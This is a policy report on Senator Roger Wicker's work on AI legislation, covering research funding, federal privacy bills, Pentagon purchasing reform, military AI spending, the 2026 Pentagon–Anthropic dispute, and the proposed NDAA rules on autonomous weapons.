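# Senator Roger Wicker on military AI and federal AI legislation

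## Wicker's career and his technology bills at the Commerce Committee

Roger Wicker, a Republican senator from Mississippi, chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the annual defense policy bill. He was previously the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles consumer privacy, telecommunications and much of federal policy on civilian technology. Both committees handle artificial intelligence (AI) legislation, and Wicker's work on it dealt first with research funding and rules for private companies, and later with weapons and military purchasing.

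Wicker was born in 1951, earned a law degree from the University of Mississippi and served in the Air Force as a military lawyer from 1976 to 1980. He stayed in the reserve until 2003. He entered the House of Representatives in 1995, and Mississippi's governor appointed him to a vacant Senate seat in December 2007. He chaired the Commerce Committee from January 2019 to February 2021. After Democrats took the Senate, he spent two years as the committee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. In January 2023 he became ranking member of Armed Services, where he published a plan for much higher defense spending, and in January 2025 he became its chair. His chairmanship is due to end in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress after winning the November 2026 midterms, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026).

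### What a chair controls, and how the defense bill works

A committee chair decides which subjects get hearings, which bills come up for a committee vote and when. The chair also hires the majority's staff, who usually write the draft that other members start from. A ranking member has a smaller staff and can bargain, but cannot put a bill on the agenda. The chair still has only one vote. The current Armed Services Committee has 14 Republicans and 13 members on the Democratic side, so an amendment the chair opposes can pass if one Republican votes with the Democratic side.

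The Senate Armed Services Committee's main product is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorizes spending levels, while separate appropriations laws supply the money. Subcommittees draft their portions, the full committee amends and approves the bill, and the chair reports it to the Senate. The House Armed Services Committee follows the same process in the House. Leaders of the two committees then negotiate a compromise, both chambers vote on it, and the president signs or vetoes it. A provision can be dropped at any of these stages, and new ones can be added as late as the final negotiation.

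Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades. Most bills never get a floor vote, so members with stalled proposals have good reason to attach them to the one large bill that is nearly sure to pass. Some of these additions have little to do with defense. Wicker's first AI measure became law as part of an NDAA when he chaired the Commerce Committee.

This procedure makes a senator's views hard to read. Public statements are the most direct account of what Wicker wants people to think he believes, but a joint press release commits him to nothing. A bill he sponsors is better evidence, because he chose the text and put his name first on it, although senators also introduce bills that they know will go nowhere. A recorded vote has consequences and shows clearly which side he took, but a yes on a defense bill of a thousand pages or more is weak evidence of his view on any one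 page, and a voice vote leaves no record of how individual senators voted. Committee text is the easiest to misread, because it goes to the Senate under the chair's name but contains whatever a majority of members put there, including things the chair merely tolerated or voted against.

### The Industries of the Future Act

Wicker introduced the Industries of the Future Act in January 2020 with fellow Republican Cory Gardner and Democrats Tammy Baldwin and Gary Peters. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2020), covered AI, quantum information science, biotechnology, advanced manufacturing and next-generation wireless networks. It required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to give Congress a plan to double civilian federal research investment in AI and quantum information science by fiscal year 2022, and another to raise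 investment in all the listed industries to $10 billion a year by fiscal year 2025.

The case for the bill rested on competition with China. The report from Wicker's Senate Commerce Committee, *Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2020), noted that China's share of world research spending had risen from 2.2 percent to 20 percent between 1991 and 2016, while the US share fell from 37 to 25.1 percent. Federal research spending had also fallen, from $126.6 billion in 2010 to $121 billion in 2017. Wicker's own, blander statement in the committee's *Committee Leaders Introduce Industries of the Future Bill* credited past research investment with making the country "a global leader in science and technology" and did not mention risks from AI.

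But the bill ordered only plans, not spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimated its cost at under $500,000 over five years, and the committee noted that it would create no new programs or regulation. It passed the committee on a voice vote in March 2020, and Congress then included it in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 as section 9412. *Industries of the Future Act of 2020*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, shows that the text changed little. The enacted version kept both targets and an advisory council of federal officials, due to expire six years after enactment, on January 1, 2027. It did drop the council seat that Wicker's bill had reserved for the Office of Management and Budget, the agency that assembles the president's budget request, which looks like a real loss for a law meant to change federal spending.

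OSTP (2022) reported the results under the next administration:

| Civilian federal research, $ millions | 2019 (actual) | 2022 (requested) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,115 | 1,670 | +50% |
| Quantum information science | 449 | 877 | +95% |
| Both together | 1,564 | 2,547 | +63% |

Doubling would have taken about $3.1 billion, so the request fell about $580 million short, with nearly all of the shortfall in AI. It is harder to judge whether the $10 billion target was met. OSTP said it was, based on the total for all federal research on information technology, quantum science and nanotechnology. That total counts some projects twice, as OSTP acknowledged, and leaves out most biotechnology. The total was already $11.3 billion in 2020, before Wicker's measure became law. The act gave Congress figures and a stated goal, but there is little sign that it changed the budget.

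Wicker returned to AI research policy in 2024, when he was an ordinary member of Commerce. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* lists him among seven senators leading the Future of AI Innovation Act, though he was not one of the four who first introduced it. The bill would have given a legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body for AI testing and standards. Supporters hoped to attach it to must-pass legislation but failed, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The original four reintroduced the bill in February 2026, after the institute had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads*, did not name Wicker. This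 is weak evidence of any change in his position, because senators often join a bill late, as he did with this one the first time.

### The SAFE DATA Act

Wicker's more ambitious work at Commerce was on privacy, and his first real rules for algorithms were in a privacy bill. He circulated a draft in November 2019 and introduced a revised version with three Republican colleagues in September 2020. The National Law Review's *Senate Republicans Stitch Together Safe Data Ideas into New Bill* says the bill would give consumers the rights that California and the European Union had already granted. He reintroduced it in July 2021 with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It went to the Commerce Committee, which Democrats now ran, and ProPublica's *SAFE DATA Act* lists no further action.

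The U.S. Senate's *Setting an American Framework to Ensure Data Access, Transparency, and Accountability Act* (2020) let people see the data a company held on them, correct it, have it deleted or stripped of identifying details, and take a copy elsewhere. Companies had 90 days to answer these requests. They needed a person's express consent before processing sensitive data, and had to let people opt out of the collection of other data. They could collect only what was reasonably necessary, but the bill's definition of necessary included whatever a company needed for uses described in its own privacy policy, so a company could loosen the limit by rewriting the policy.

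The bill's rules on algorithms were light for companies other than large online platforms. *Privacy Bill Essentials*, a summary by the law firm Hinshaw, traces parts of the bill to two earlier proposals on content feeds and manipulative website design.

- On discrimination, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had to pass evidence of illegal bias to the agencies responsible, study how algorithms might break anti-discrimination law, and publish guidance. Companies had no duty to test their own systems for bias.
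- On deepfakes, which the bill called "digital content forgeries," the federal standards institute had to write a definition and run a prize competition for ways to detect them. The FTC had to report on the harm they do.
- On content feeds, a platform that chose what users see by drawing inferences from their personal data had to tell them so. It also had to offer a version without those inferences, one click away.

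In return, states would have lost nearly all power over the subject. The bill would have barred them from keeping or adopting any law "related to the data privacy or data security and associated activities" of the companies it covered. The only exception was for state laws that require companies to notify customers of a data breach. This is close to the strongest form of preemption, the override of state law by federal law. Because the wording included "associated activities," it might well have blocked state rules on automated decisions that use personal data, though no court ever had to decide that.

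### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

By 2022 Wicker was in the minority and needed partners. On June 2 of that year, he released a joint draft privacy bill with two House members: Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, its senior Republican. Hunton's *House Subcommittee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* calls it the "Three Corners" draft, since it came from three of the four party leaders on the House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce committees. The fourth, Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired Senate Commerce, did not sign on.

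Pallone and McMorris Rodgers introduced the draft as a House bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). Wicker was not its sponsor and never had a chance to vote on it, so the evidence for his position is his part in the negotiation and his public support. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) describes him as promoting the bill in the Senate. His support is still significant because he was backing terms that his own bill had not contained.

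The largest change was that the ADPPA required big companies to assess their own algorithms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) defined a "covered algorithm" as a process using machine learning or comparably complex techniques that makes or assists a decision about personal data, expressly including ranking and recommending what a person sees. The duty applied to "large data holders" whose algorithms posed a "consequential risk of harm." These were companies with yearly revenue of at least $250 million that handled data on more than five million people and sensitive data on more than 200,000. The harms of concern were harm to minors, unfair treatment in housing, education, employment, health care, insurance and credit, and unequal effects by race, sex, religion or disability.

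A hypothetical jobs website has $400 million in revenue and 20 million user profiles, 300,000 of which contain sensitive data. It uses machine learning to decide which vacancies each user sees. The software would have been a covered algorithm because it ranks information for individuals, and the bill would have addressed its risks because it affects access to employment. The company would have had to file an assessment with the FTC within two years of enactment and every year after that. WilmerHale's *ADPPA Formally Introduced in the House and Modified* (2022) notes that an assessment had to describe the data the algorithm used and the outputs it produced. The company would also have had to explain what it was doing to prevent harms, such as its system showing engineering jobs mostly to men. Congress, but not the public, could have requested the assessment, though the company could have chosen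 to publish a summary with its trade secrets removed. The FTC could have exempted low-risk algorithms from the assessment requirement.

A retailer that used similar software to screen applicants for jobs in its own stores would probably have been exempt from the assessments. The HR Policy Association (2022), an employers' group, told its members that the assessments would cover the screening of job applicants, but the bill's definition of personal data excluded information that a prospective employer collects from applicants and uses only for hiring. That exclusion would not have helped the jobs website, which is not the employer, so whether the bill covered a possibly biased tool could have depended on who ran it.

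The ADPPA's preemption was narrower than that of Wicker's own bill, but still broad. It displaced state laws "covered by the provisions" of the federal act, including the general privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. It preserved sixteen categories of state law, including general consumer protection and breach notification, and some laws by name, such as Illinois's strict statute on fingerprints and face scans. Since the act had its own section on algorithms, a state law requiring companies to audit similar systems would quite possibly have been preempted too. The Republicans also compromised on lawsuits. Wicker's bill had left enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, whereas the ADPPA let injured individuals sue. Hunton Privacy Blog's *House Committee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2022) describes a committee amendment that cut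 the waiting period for such suits from four years to two.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022 (*Roll Call Vote #137*, 2022). No comprehensive privacy bill had ever got that far in the House, according to Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*. Hendrix (2022) reported in *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee* that the two opponents were Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán, both California Democrats.

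California objected to the bill's preemption of state law. Its attorney general, joined by nine others, wrote to Congress that the bill set a "ceiling" on privacy rights where it should set a "floor." It would prevent states from passing stronger protections or responding to changes in technology. The committee had tried to address this by letting California's privacy agency enforce the federal law, but critics were not satisfied, because the agency would be enforcing federal rules rather than California's own. Supporters replied that the federal protections were strong and that a single national standard was worth having.

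Cantwell, by contrast, objected to what she saw as "major enforcement holes." She and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii also criticized the lack of a real duty of loyalty. The ADPPA used that phrase as a heading, but the provisions under it limited data collection and banned a list of practices. Cantwell's own privacy bill would have barred companies from using people's data in ways likely to harm them, and overridden only state laws that protected people less.

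The 53 to 2 vote suggests that the bill had enough support to pass the House, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, echoed her state's objections in September 2022 and never scheduled a floor vote. Cantwell, also a Democrat, never took the bill up in her Senate committee, and Wicker, as ranking member, could not make her. A law firm's 2022 analysis, JD Supra's *Proposed Federal Data Protection Law*, had already called passage unlikely with key Democrats withholding support and the midterm elections approaching. More concessions on state law might have won over the Californians, but Republicans had joined the negotiations to get a single national standard, and Cantwell also wanted changes on enforcement. The House committee filed its formal report on December 30, four days before that Congress ended and the bill lapsed.

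In both privacy bills Wicker offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state ones, whereas the moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 came without a federal standard to replace them. In August 2022, 48 public interest groups warned Pelosi that failure could "forestall progress on this issue for years to come." They have been right so far, and in May 2026 K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026) described yet another federal privacy bill, which would bar any state law that "relates to" its provisions.

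## Spending more on military AI and buying it faster, 2024–2025

On the Senate Armed Services Committee, Wicker worked first on the size of the military budget, and AI was a small part of that effort. He then worked on how the Pentagon spends the money, and AI was one of the main reasons he did. He made his case in two papers published under his own name before he became chair.

### The May 2024 spending plan

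Wicker released the first paper, "21st Century Peace Through Strength," on May 29, 2024 (Corder, 2024, *Senator Wicker*). In it he proposed raising the defense budget for fiscal year 2025 by $55 billion, to $950 billion. He wanted further increases above inflation over the next five to seven years, until defense spending rose from about 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) to 5 percent. His model was Ronald Reagan's buildup in the 1980s, when the share came close to 6 percent.

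Wicker based this on what he called "the most dangerous threat environment since World War II." He argued that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were arming one another and might attack in more than one region at once, so the US military should be able to fight two wars. He considered China by far the most serious threat and cited outside estimates that it spent over $700 billion a year on its military.

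The plan has very little about AI. Its one direct claim is that AI breakthroughs "add to the complexity of the cyber domain," and Wicker did not explain how. His list of proposed spending has two items with AI in the name: $11.5 million for a trial in depots, shipyards and factories, and $3 million for a trial in managing contracts. Together they come to less than 0.03 percent of the $55 billion.

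Wicker thought the Navy had been too slow to adopt uncrewed vessels. He wanted it to buy small armed boats from several suppliers, with "autonomy that can operate in denied environments using swarm behaviors." A denied environment is one where an enemy can jam signals or attack anything that enters. For the Air Force, he wanted more companies building Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. He also wanted US allies in the Middle East to share intelligence through the Maven Smart System or something similar. Maven is Palantir's AI-enabled software for targeting and intelligence.

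The items listed for uncrewed craft add up to about $785 million, or 1.4 percent of the total. That is less than the $1.25 billion he wanted for new F-16 fighters. "No amount of advanced capabilities can substitute for traditional air power," he wrote. In mid-2024, then, Wicker saw autonomy as a useful addition to a force that still needed many more ships and crewed aircraft. He proposed no limits on what an autonomous weapon could do without a human decision.

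### The FoRGED Act

Wicker introduced the Fostering Reform and Government Efficiency in Defense (FoRGED) Act on December 19, 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended. The bill had no realistic chance of passing in that time, but it gave him a draft for the next year's NDAA. He released a second paper, "Restoring Freedom's Forge," with it. "Now we need to discuss how we can spend smarter," he said in *Senator Wicker Announces Pentagon Reform and Innovation Proposal* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2024).

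AI was much more central to the second paper, in which Wicker wrote that the Pentagon "cannot spend its way back into technology leadership" in AI or most other critical fields. US defense research had fallen from 36 percent of the world's research spending in 1960 to 3 percent in 2019, while the chipmaker Nvidia had put 27 percent of its sales into research in a single year. The Pentagon therefore needed technology from companies that had plenty of other customers and could turn it down, so Wicker concluded that it had to become a better customer.

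Wicker's first remedy was to repeal rules. The U.S. Senate's *Fostering Reform and Government Efficiency in Defense Act* (2024) opens with a list of 285 repeals. One would end a two-year limit on the supplies the military keeps in stock, which Wicker thought unworkable because some parts take three years to arrive. Another would end a prize competition, created a year earlier, for technology that detects and watermarks AI-generated content, though his own SAFE DATA Act had ordered a similar competition for deepfakes. He had asked for two AI trials in his May plan, but by 2024 he was also complaining that Congress kept ordering AI demonstrations that the Pentagon could run without its permission, and attaching reporting requirements to them.

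The bill's larger change was to make commercial buying the default. Federal law already preferred commercial products, but contracting officers, the officials who negotiate and sign contracts, had to complete a lengthy determination before treating a purchase as commercial. Wicker said about 20 percent of the Pentagon's main contracts were commercial purchases, mostly of mundane goods. Under his proposal, officers would start with commercial terms and have to justify any other terms in writing.

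FoRGED would also exempt "nontraditional" defense contractors from many accounting and pricing rules. This legal category includes small businesses and other companies that have not recently held contracts under the full defense accounting rules. Many AI companies would qualify.

### How the rules would change for a software company

A hypothetical company with 80 employees sells shipping lines subscriptions to software that uses AI to find corrosion in photographs of ship hulls. The Navy wants to buy it for the whole fleet, at about $11 million a year.

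In the old process, as Wicker described it, the Navy would start by writing detailed requirements, often before it knew what companies could offer. The manager buying the software would need approvals from officials outside the program, and a typical purchasing strategy went through 50 offices. The company might quickly win a small prototype contract under a flexible agreement called an "other transaction," but to supply the whole fleet it would probably have to compete again under the ordinary rules. Wicker cited a 2017 federal audit that found contracts between $10 million and $100 million took nearly two years to award. Wicker (2025) wrote in *Wicker Outlines Pentagon Reform Plan* that many small technology companies give up and find simpler customers in the private sector.

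Pricing could be another obstacle. If the officer did not accept the software as commercial, the company might have to open its accounts and charge its costs plus a profit of around 10 percent. With costs of $10 million, it would charge $11 million and keep $1 million. If better engineering then cut its costs by 90 percent, the price would fall to $1.1 million and the profit to $100,000. Wicker objected to pricing by cost because a company that became more efficient would earn less.

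Under FoRGED, one official, called a portfolio acquisition executive, would control the requirements, purchasing and support staff for a group of related programs. That executive could set a broad goal, such as finding hull damage sooner, and revise the details after sailors had tried the software. The company would answer an open call for commercial solutions, and the Navy would choose on merit. After a successful prototype, the company could receive the larger contract without a new competition. It could bill by usage, as it does with shipping lines, and would not need a special accounting system. The Navy would judge the price by what the software saved or achieved.

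Some of these routes already existed. The Pentagon had a faster process for buying software, and offices such as the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, often used open calls. Wicker complained that most contracting officers did not. His bill did less about the budget than his paper recommended. He wrote that weapons funding needs a three-year lead time and wanted to merge thousands of narrow budget lines, but the bill's budget section began with a review. The corrosion company could still finish a good prototype and find that the Navy had not set aside money to buy it.

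### The 2025 budget law

The extra money came first, through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. Republicans used it for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. Wicker wrote the defense part with House Armed Services Committee Chairman Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican. Unlike an NDAA, the act provided funding directly. It added about $150 billion for defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate NDAA to keep acquisition reform provisions boosting nontraditional defense firms* (2025).

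Its larger items for AI and uncrewed systems included:

| Purpose | $ millions |
|---|---|
| Medium uncrewed surface vessels | 2,100 |
| Small uncrewed surface vessels | 1,534 |
| Expanding the small-drone industry | 1,400 |
| Uncrewed underwater vehicles | 1,300 |
| Autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding | 450 |
| AI work at Cyber Command | 250 |
| AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems | 145 |

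The first four items total about $6.3 billion, eight times what Wicker had listed for uncrewed craft a year earlier. The three AI items total $845 million, compared with $14.5 million in his plan. These comparisons are rough because his plan covered one year, while the Pentagon could spend this money over several. Most of the $150 billion still went to other things, but his priorities had clearly moved toward autonomy. Wicker (2025) presented the new money and the purchasing reforms as the two halves of his program in *The Pentagon needs major reform. Now is our chance*.

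### The purchasing reforms in the FY2026 NDAA

The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 was the first under Wicker's chairmanship. His committee approved it 26 to 1 on July 9, 2025, supporting $925 billion in national defense funding. The Senate passed it 77 to 20, and Congress gave final approval on December 17. Members also fought over whether to add measures on chip exports and state AI laws.

Wicker put much of FoRGED into the committee's bill but gave up parts of it. Breaking Defense reported that he made changes to ease the concerns of the biggest contractors. The number of repeals also fell from 285. Wicker (2025) said in *Wicker Introduces Congress’ Annual Defense Bill* that the main repeal provision would remove 86 purchasing policies. FoRGED would have created a joint board on military requirements and spending. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2026 National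 Defense Authorization Act*, the committee's bill instead ordered a study of whether to have one.

Portfolio acquisition executives, a stronger preference for commercial products, and exemptions for nontraditional contractors were three of the central ideas that became law. Wicker shares the credit with Rogers and Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on Rogers's committee, who had their own purchasing bill in the House, the SPEED Act. The Pentagon was also moving in the same direction. On November 7, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth endorsed a "commercial first" approach and recognized Wicker's leading role in reform, according to a statement from Wicker's office, *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on Secretary Hegseth’s Acquisition Reform Speech* (2025).

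After final passage, Wicker called the reforms "the most sweeping upgrades to the Pentagon's business practices in 60 years" in the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Chairman Wicker* (2025). That may be true of the law's text, but whether the Pentagon buys faster depends on thousands of contracting officers. Wicker's own paper describes how contracting officers kept avoiding commercial products after Congress told them in the 1990s to prefer buying them.

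### The AI provisions in the FY2026 NDAA

Section 1513 of the same law orders the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering dangers such as model tampering and theft. These requirements work against the purchasing reforms. The corrosion company would escape defense accounting rules but have to follow security rules that its shipping customers may never ask for. That trade seems reasonable, because a foreign intelligence service has far more reason to tamper with software the Navy relies on than with software used by shipping companies, and accounting rules do nothing to prevent tampering.

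Section 1533 creates a team from across the department to assess AI models. In the committee's version, the team had to develop a standard way to assess them and track each model's "lineage," meaning where it came from and how it was built. It also had to speed up development of models made for defense. A team that must both assess models and speed up their development may find it hard to tell a military service that its new model is not ready.

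Section 1535 sets up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). It must also propose policies for adopting such systems and managing their risks, but it cannot veto purchases.

Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. It also restricts contractors' use of such AI in defense work.

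The bill that Wicker's committee approved in July already included the security requirements and the assessment team, but the committee's summary does not attribute them to any one senator. There is no good evidence that Wicker wrote them, and his announcement of the bill's passage did not mention any of these four sections.

Wicker did advertise one AI measure, $10 million for Army systems that identify drone swarms and help soldiers "automate a 'kill chain'" to shoot them down. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. He listed the money among the bill's benefits for Mississippi, alongside military buildings and boats, so he probably advertised it partly because of local interest.

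### The case against buying faster

*Acquisition Reform, at a Crossroads*, a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, warned that the changes under way at the White House and in Congress could reduce competition and raise prices. It based this warning on the 1990s, when the government last loosened its purchasing rules on a similar scale. Wicker, by contrast, thought the 1990s reforms were sound but had weakened as officials added rules back. A commercial contract that once had about 50 special government clauses came to have more than 150.

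The Pentagon can judge a price more easily when a product has other buyers. The Navy can compare its price for the corrosion software with what shipping lines pay, but targeting software made only for the military has no such market price. If its maker is also exempt from showing its costs, the Pentagon could go on paying $11 million a year for something that now costs $1 million to provide. Wicker answered that officials should look at how much a product saves and what it does for the military user, and that a company risking its own money deserves a return. He would have kept cost reporting for traditional contractors that take no such risk. His argument is fair where several companies are competing, but weaker once one of them has won a follow-on contract without competition and the military depends on its software.

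Wicker proposed that the executive in charge of a program, rather than an outside official, should approve its test plan. He argued that dozens of outsiders could delay a program without being accountable for the result, though he acknowledged that "one or two" might be useful. He also wanted independent testers and military users to evaluate prototypes before large orders. But an executive whose job is to deliver quickly has a reason to approve an easy test plan. This matters more for AI than for most equipment, because a model can do well on familiar data and fail in conditions that nobody thought to test. The committee's bill created a separate testing route for software, which could help if it leads to testing every update but do harm if it mainly reduces testing.

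For oversight, Wicker proposed giving Congress live access to data on programs and spending in exchange for letting the Pentagon move money more freely. He also wanted reporting requirements in law to expire after five years. Live data would reach Congress much sooner than an annual report. But it would mostly show schedules and spending, and a program can be on time and within budget while its AI performs badly.

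## Autonomous weapons, drones and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Both armies in Ukraine use enormous numbers of small drones. Many cost a few hundred dollars, and most do not come back. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so manufacturers have added software that lets the drone finish its attack without it. Armies now have to decide how much of an attack a commander may leave to software.

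Wicker has long supported arming Ukraine and voted for the large aid law of April 2024. A year later, the budget law he wrote with Mike Rogers put $1.4 billion into expanding the American small-drone industry. In June 2026, he said in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* that "the character of warfare is changing rapidly." The bill his committee had just approved has sections on low-cost weapons, the drone industry and a working group with Ukraine on defense innovation. It also covers multiyear purchases of F-35 and F-15EX fighters and a larger minimum fleet of amphibious warships. This fits Wicker's 2024 spending plan, in which drones would supplement a bigger conventional force. He does not seem to have concluded that cheap drones can replace expensive ships and jets.

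### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was the Pentagon's main AI supplier in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk," which would effectively blacklist it. He gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* reported that the Pentagon could also use the Defense Production Act to force the company to adapt Claude to military needs. That second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a supply chain risk.

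Both sides had a reasonable case. A supplier that can veto lawful operations has a power no voter gave it, and the military might lose access to its software in the middle of a war. But "any lawful use" is a loose standard where Congress has passed few laws. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on Wicker's committee, blamed the dispute on Congress's failure to set clear limits on AI in lethal weapons. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the committee, called the public quarrel "sophomoric" and wanted Congress to weigh in on any tool that could enable mass surveillance.

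Wicker was calmer, saying on February 26, "I think that's going to be resolved." He added, "If Anthropic doesn't choose to follow this business plan, there are other sources." He treated the dispute as a commercial disagreement, and on those terms he had a point, because the Pentagon could buy AI from several companies. But blacklisting a company goes much further than changing suppliers. It is also in tension with his 2024 argument that the Pentagon must become a better customer because technology companies can turn it down.

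The next day, with the deadline hours away, Wicker and three other senators signed a private letter about the dispute. The others were Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on Armed Services, and Republican Mitch McConnell of Kentucky and Democrat Chris Coons of Delaware, who lead the Senate subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill. The letter suggests that Wicker took the matter more seriously than his remarks to reporters implied, though he was only one of four signers.

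Hegseth went ahead with the designation, and Anthropic sued. In August, a federal court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims and permanently blocked the government's action. According to Gellis and Masnick, in *supply chain risk*, the court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The Pentagon did not back down. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration divided over the company. In September, Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, Anthropic lost a legal fight over the designation.

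### Who wrote the committee's rules

By then Wicker's committee had taken up the underlying questions in its version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The committee finished work on June 10 and approved the bill 18 to 9, a much closer vote than the previous year's 26 to 1.

The main rules on autonomous weapons came from Democrats. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill that Coons and Reed introduced on June 8, two days before the committee finished. The Republican majority accepted that language into the draft, along with large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, both Democrats.

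As chair, Wicker almost certainly agreed to this, but there is no good evidence that he wrote any of it. In his statement on the bill, he praised its "thoughtful approaches on artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons, low-cost munitions, and cyber operations," but did not discuss any of the limits. One part of the text conflicts with his 2024 position that the executive in charge of a program should approve its test plan. The committee's rules make the Pentagon's independent testing director responsible for checking autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route is used.

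### What the rules would require

The central provision, section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable," with appropriate human oversight. The requirements apply to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting, such as software that helps confirm that a building is a valid target.

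Commanders and operators would keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. They would need enough training and information to understand what a weapon is doing, and a way to stop it. The military would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets and what its operators did. Section 1653 adds that reviewers must be able to identify the people responsible after any use of force. It also calls for exercises that test for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

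The bill is less clear about when a human must be able to intervene. One provision requires, without qualification, "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. Another requires controls for stopping an attack at every stage, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design." A weapon built to work without a radio link could comply with the second provision but violate the first.

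It has a similar gap on human judgment. The Pentagon would sort weapons into two "levels of human judgment," but the definitions are based only on risk and don't specify how much judgment a person must exercise at either level. A weapon belongs in Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no danger to human life, and in Level 2 if the danger is moderate or high. Level 2 weapons must meet every testing requirement, while Level 1 weapons have to meet only the relevant ones.

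The Pentagon would also keep a central repository of incidents, modeled on the reporting systems that airlines and pilots use to learn from near misses. Military personnel would have to report a system that chose the wrong target even if someone stopped it before it fired.

The bill then prohibits three uses of AI and autonomy, unless another statute provides otherwise:

- making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
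- using lethal force through an autonomous weapon without "appropriate levels of human judgment"
- monitoring, profiling or targeting people in the United States, or analyzing information about them in ways the Constitution does not permit

The nuclear ban is fairly clear, though it would still let AI help choose targets for nuclear weapons. The surveillance ban is much weaker than it looks, because it exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law." If an agency may lawfully buy Americans' location data from a broker, the ban would not stop it from using AI to search that data. A separate clause limits the section's requirements to autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. Read literally, that clause could exclude most surveillance software from the ban.

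The bill would not have given Anthropic what it asked for in February. It permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review and adds procedures that the Pentagon would have to follow before using them. Its surveillance limit comes close to the Pentagon's standard of any lawful use.

### One drone under the rules

A hypothetical company offers the Army a drone that hunts mobile air-defense launchers. A commander marks an area five miles square on a map and gives the drone 40 minutes. The drone searches the area, selects a launcher and attacks it without human approval, even if the enemy has jammed its radio.

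The Army would first have to work out whether the rules apply. The bill exempts weapons that home in on one target that a person has individually picked, which would exempt many of the drones now flying in Ukraine. This drone chooses among possible targets, so it is not exempt. But the bill's definition of an autonomous weapon has a looser exclusion, under which a weapon does not count merely because it uses terminal guidance (steering in the last part of its flight) to find a "target class" that a person chose before launch. The company could argue that air-defense launchers are a target class. The Pentagon could reply that a 40-minute search is far more than terminal guidance, and that the targeting software is covered AI in any case. The Pentagon's reply seems stronger, but the bill should be worded to rule out the company's argument.

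If the rules apply, the drone falls into Level 2, because a mistake could kill people. Before the Army builds a prototype, the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defense secretary designates, must review the design in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The reviewer must confirm that the drone will stay within the commander's limits of time and place. If the drone finds nothing in 40 minutes, it must break off or get new instructions. The reviewer also checks the protections against hacking, the risk to people and vehicles that are not targets, and the testing plan. Pentagon lawyers complete a preliminary legal review.

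The independent testing director must then confirm that the drone works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The tests would probably include decoys, jamming and farm vehicles that look like launchers from above. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software when they find a fault.

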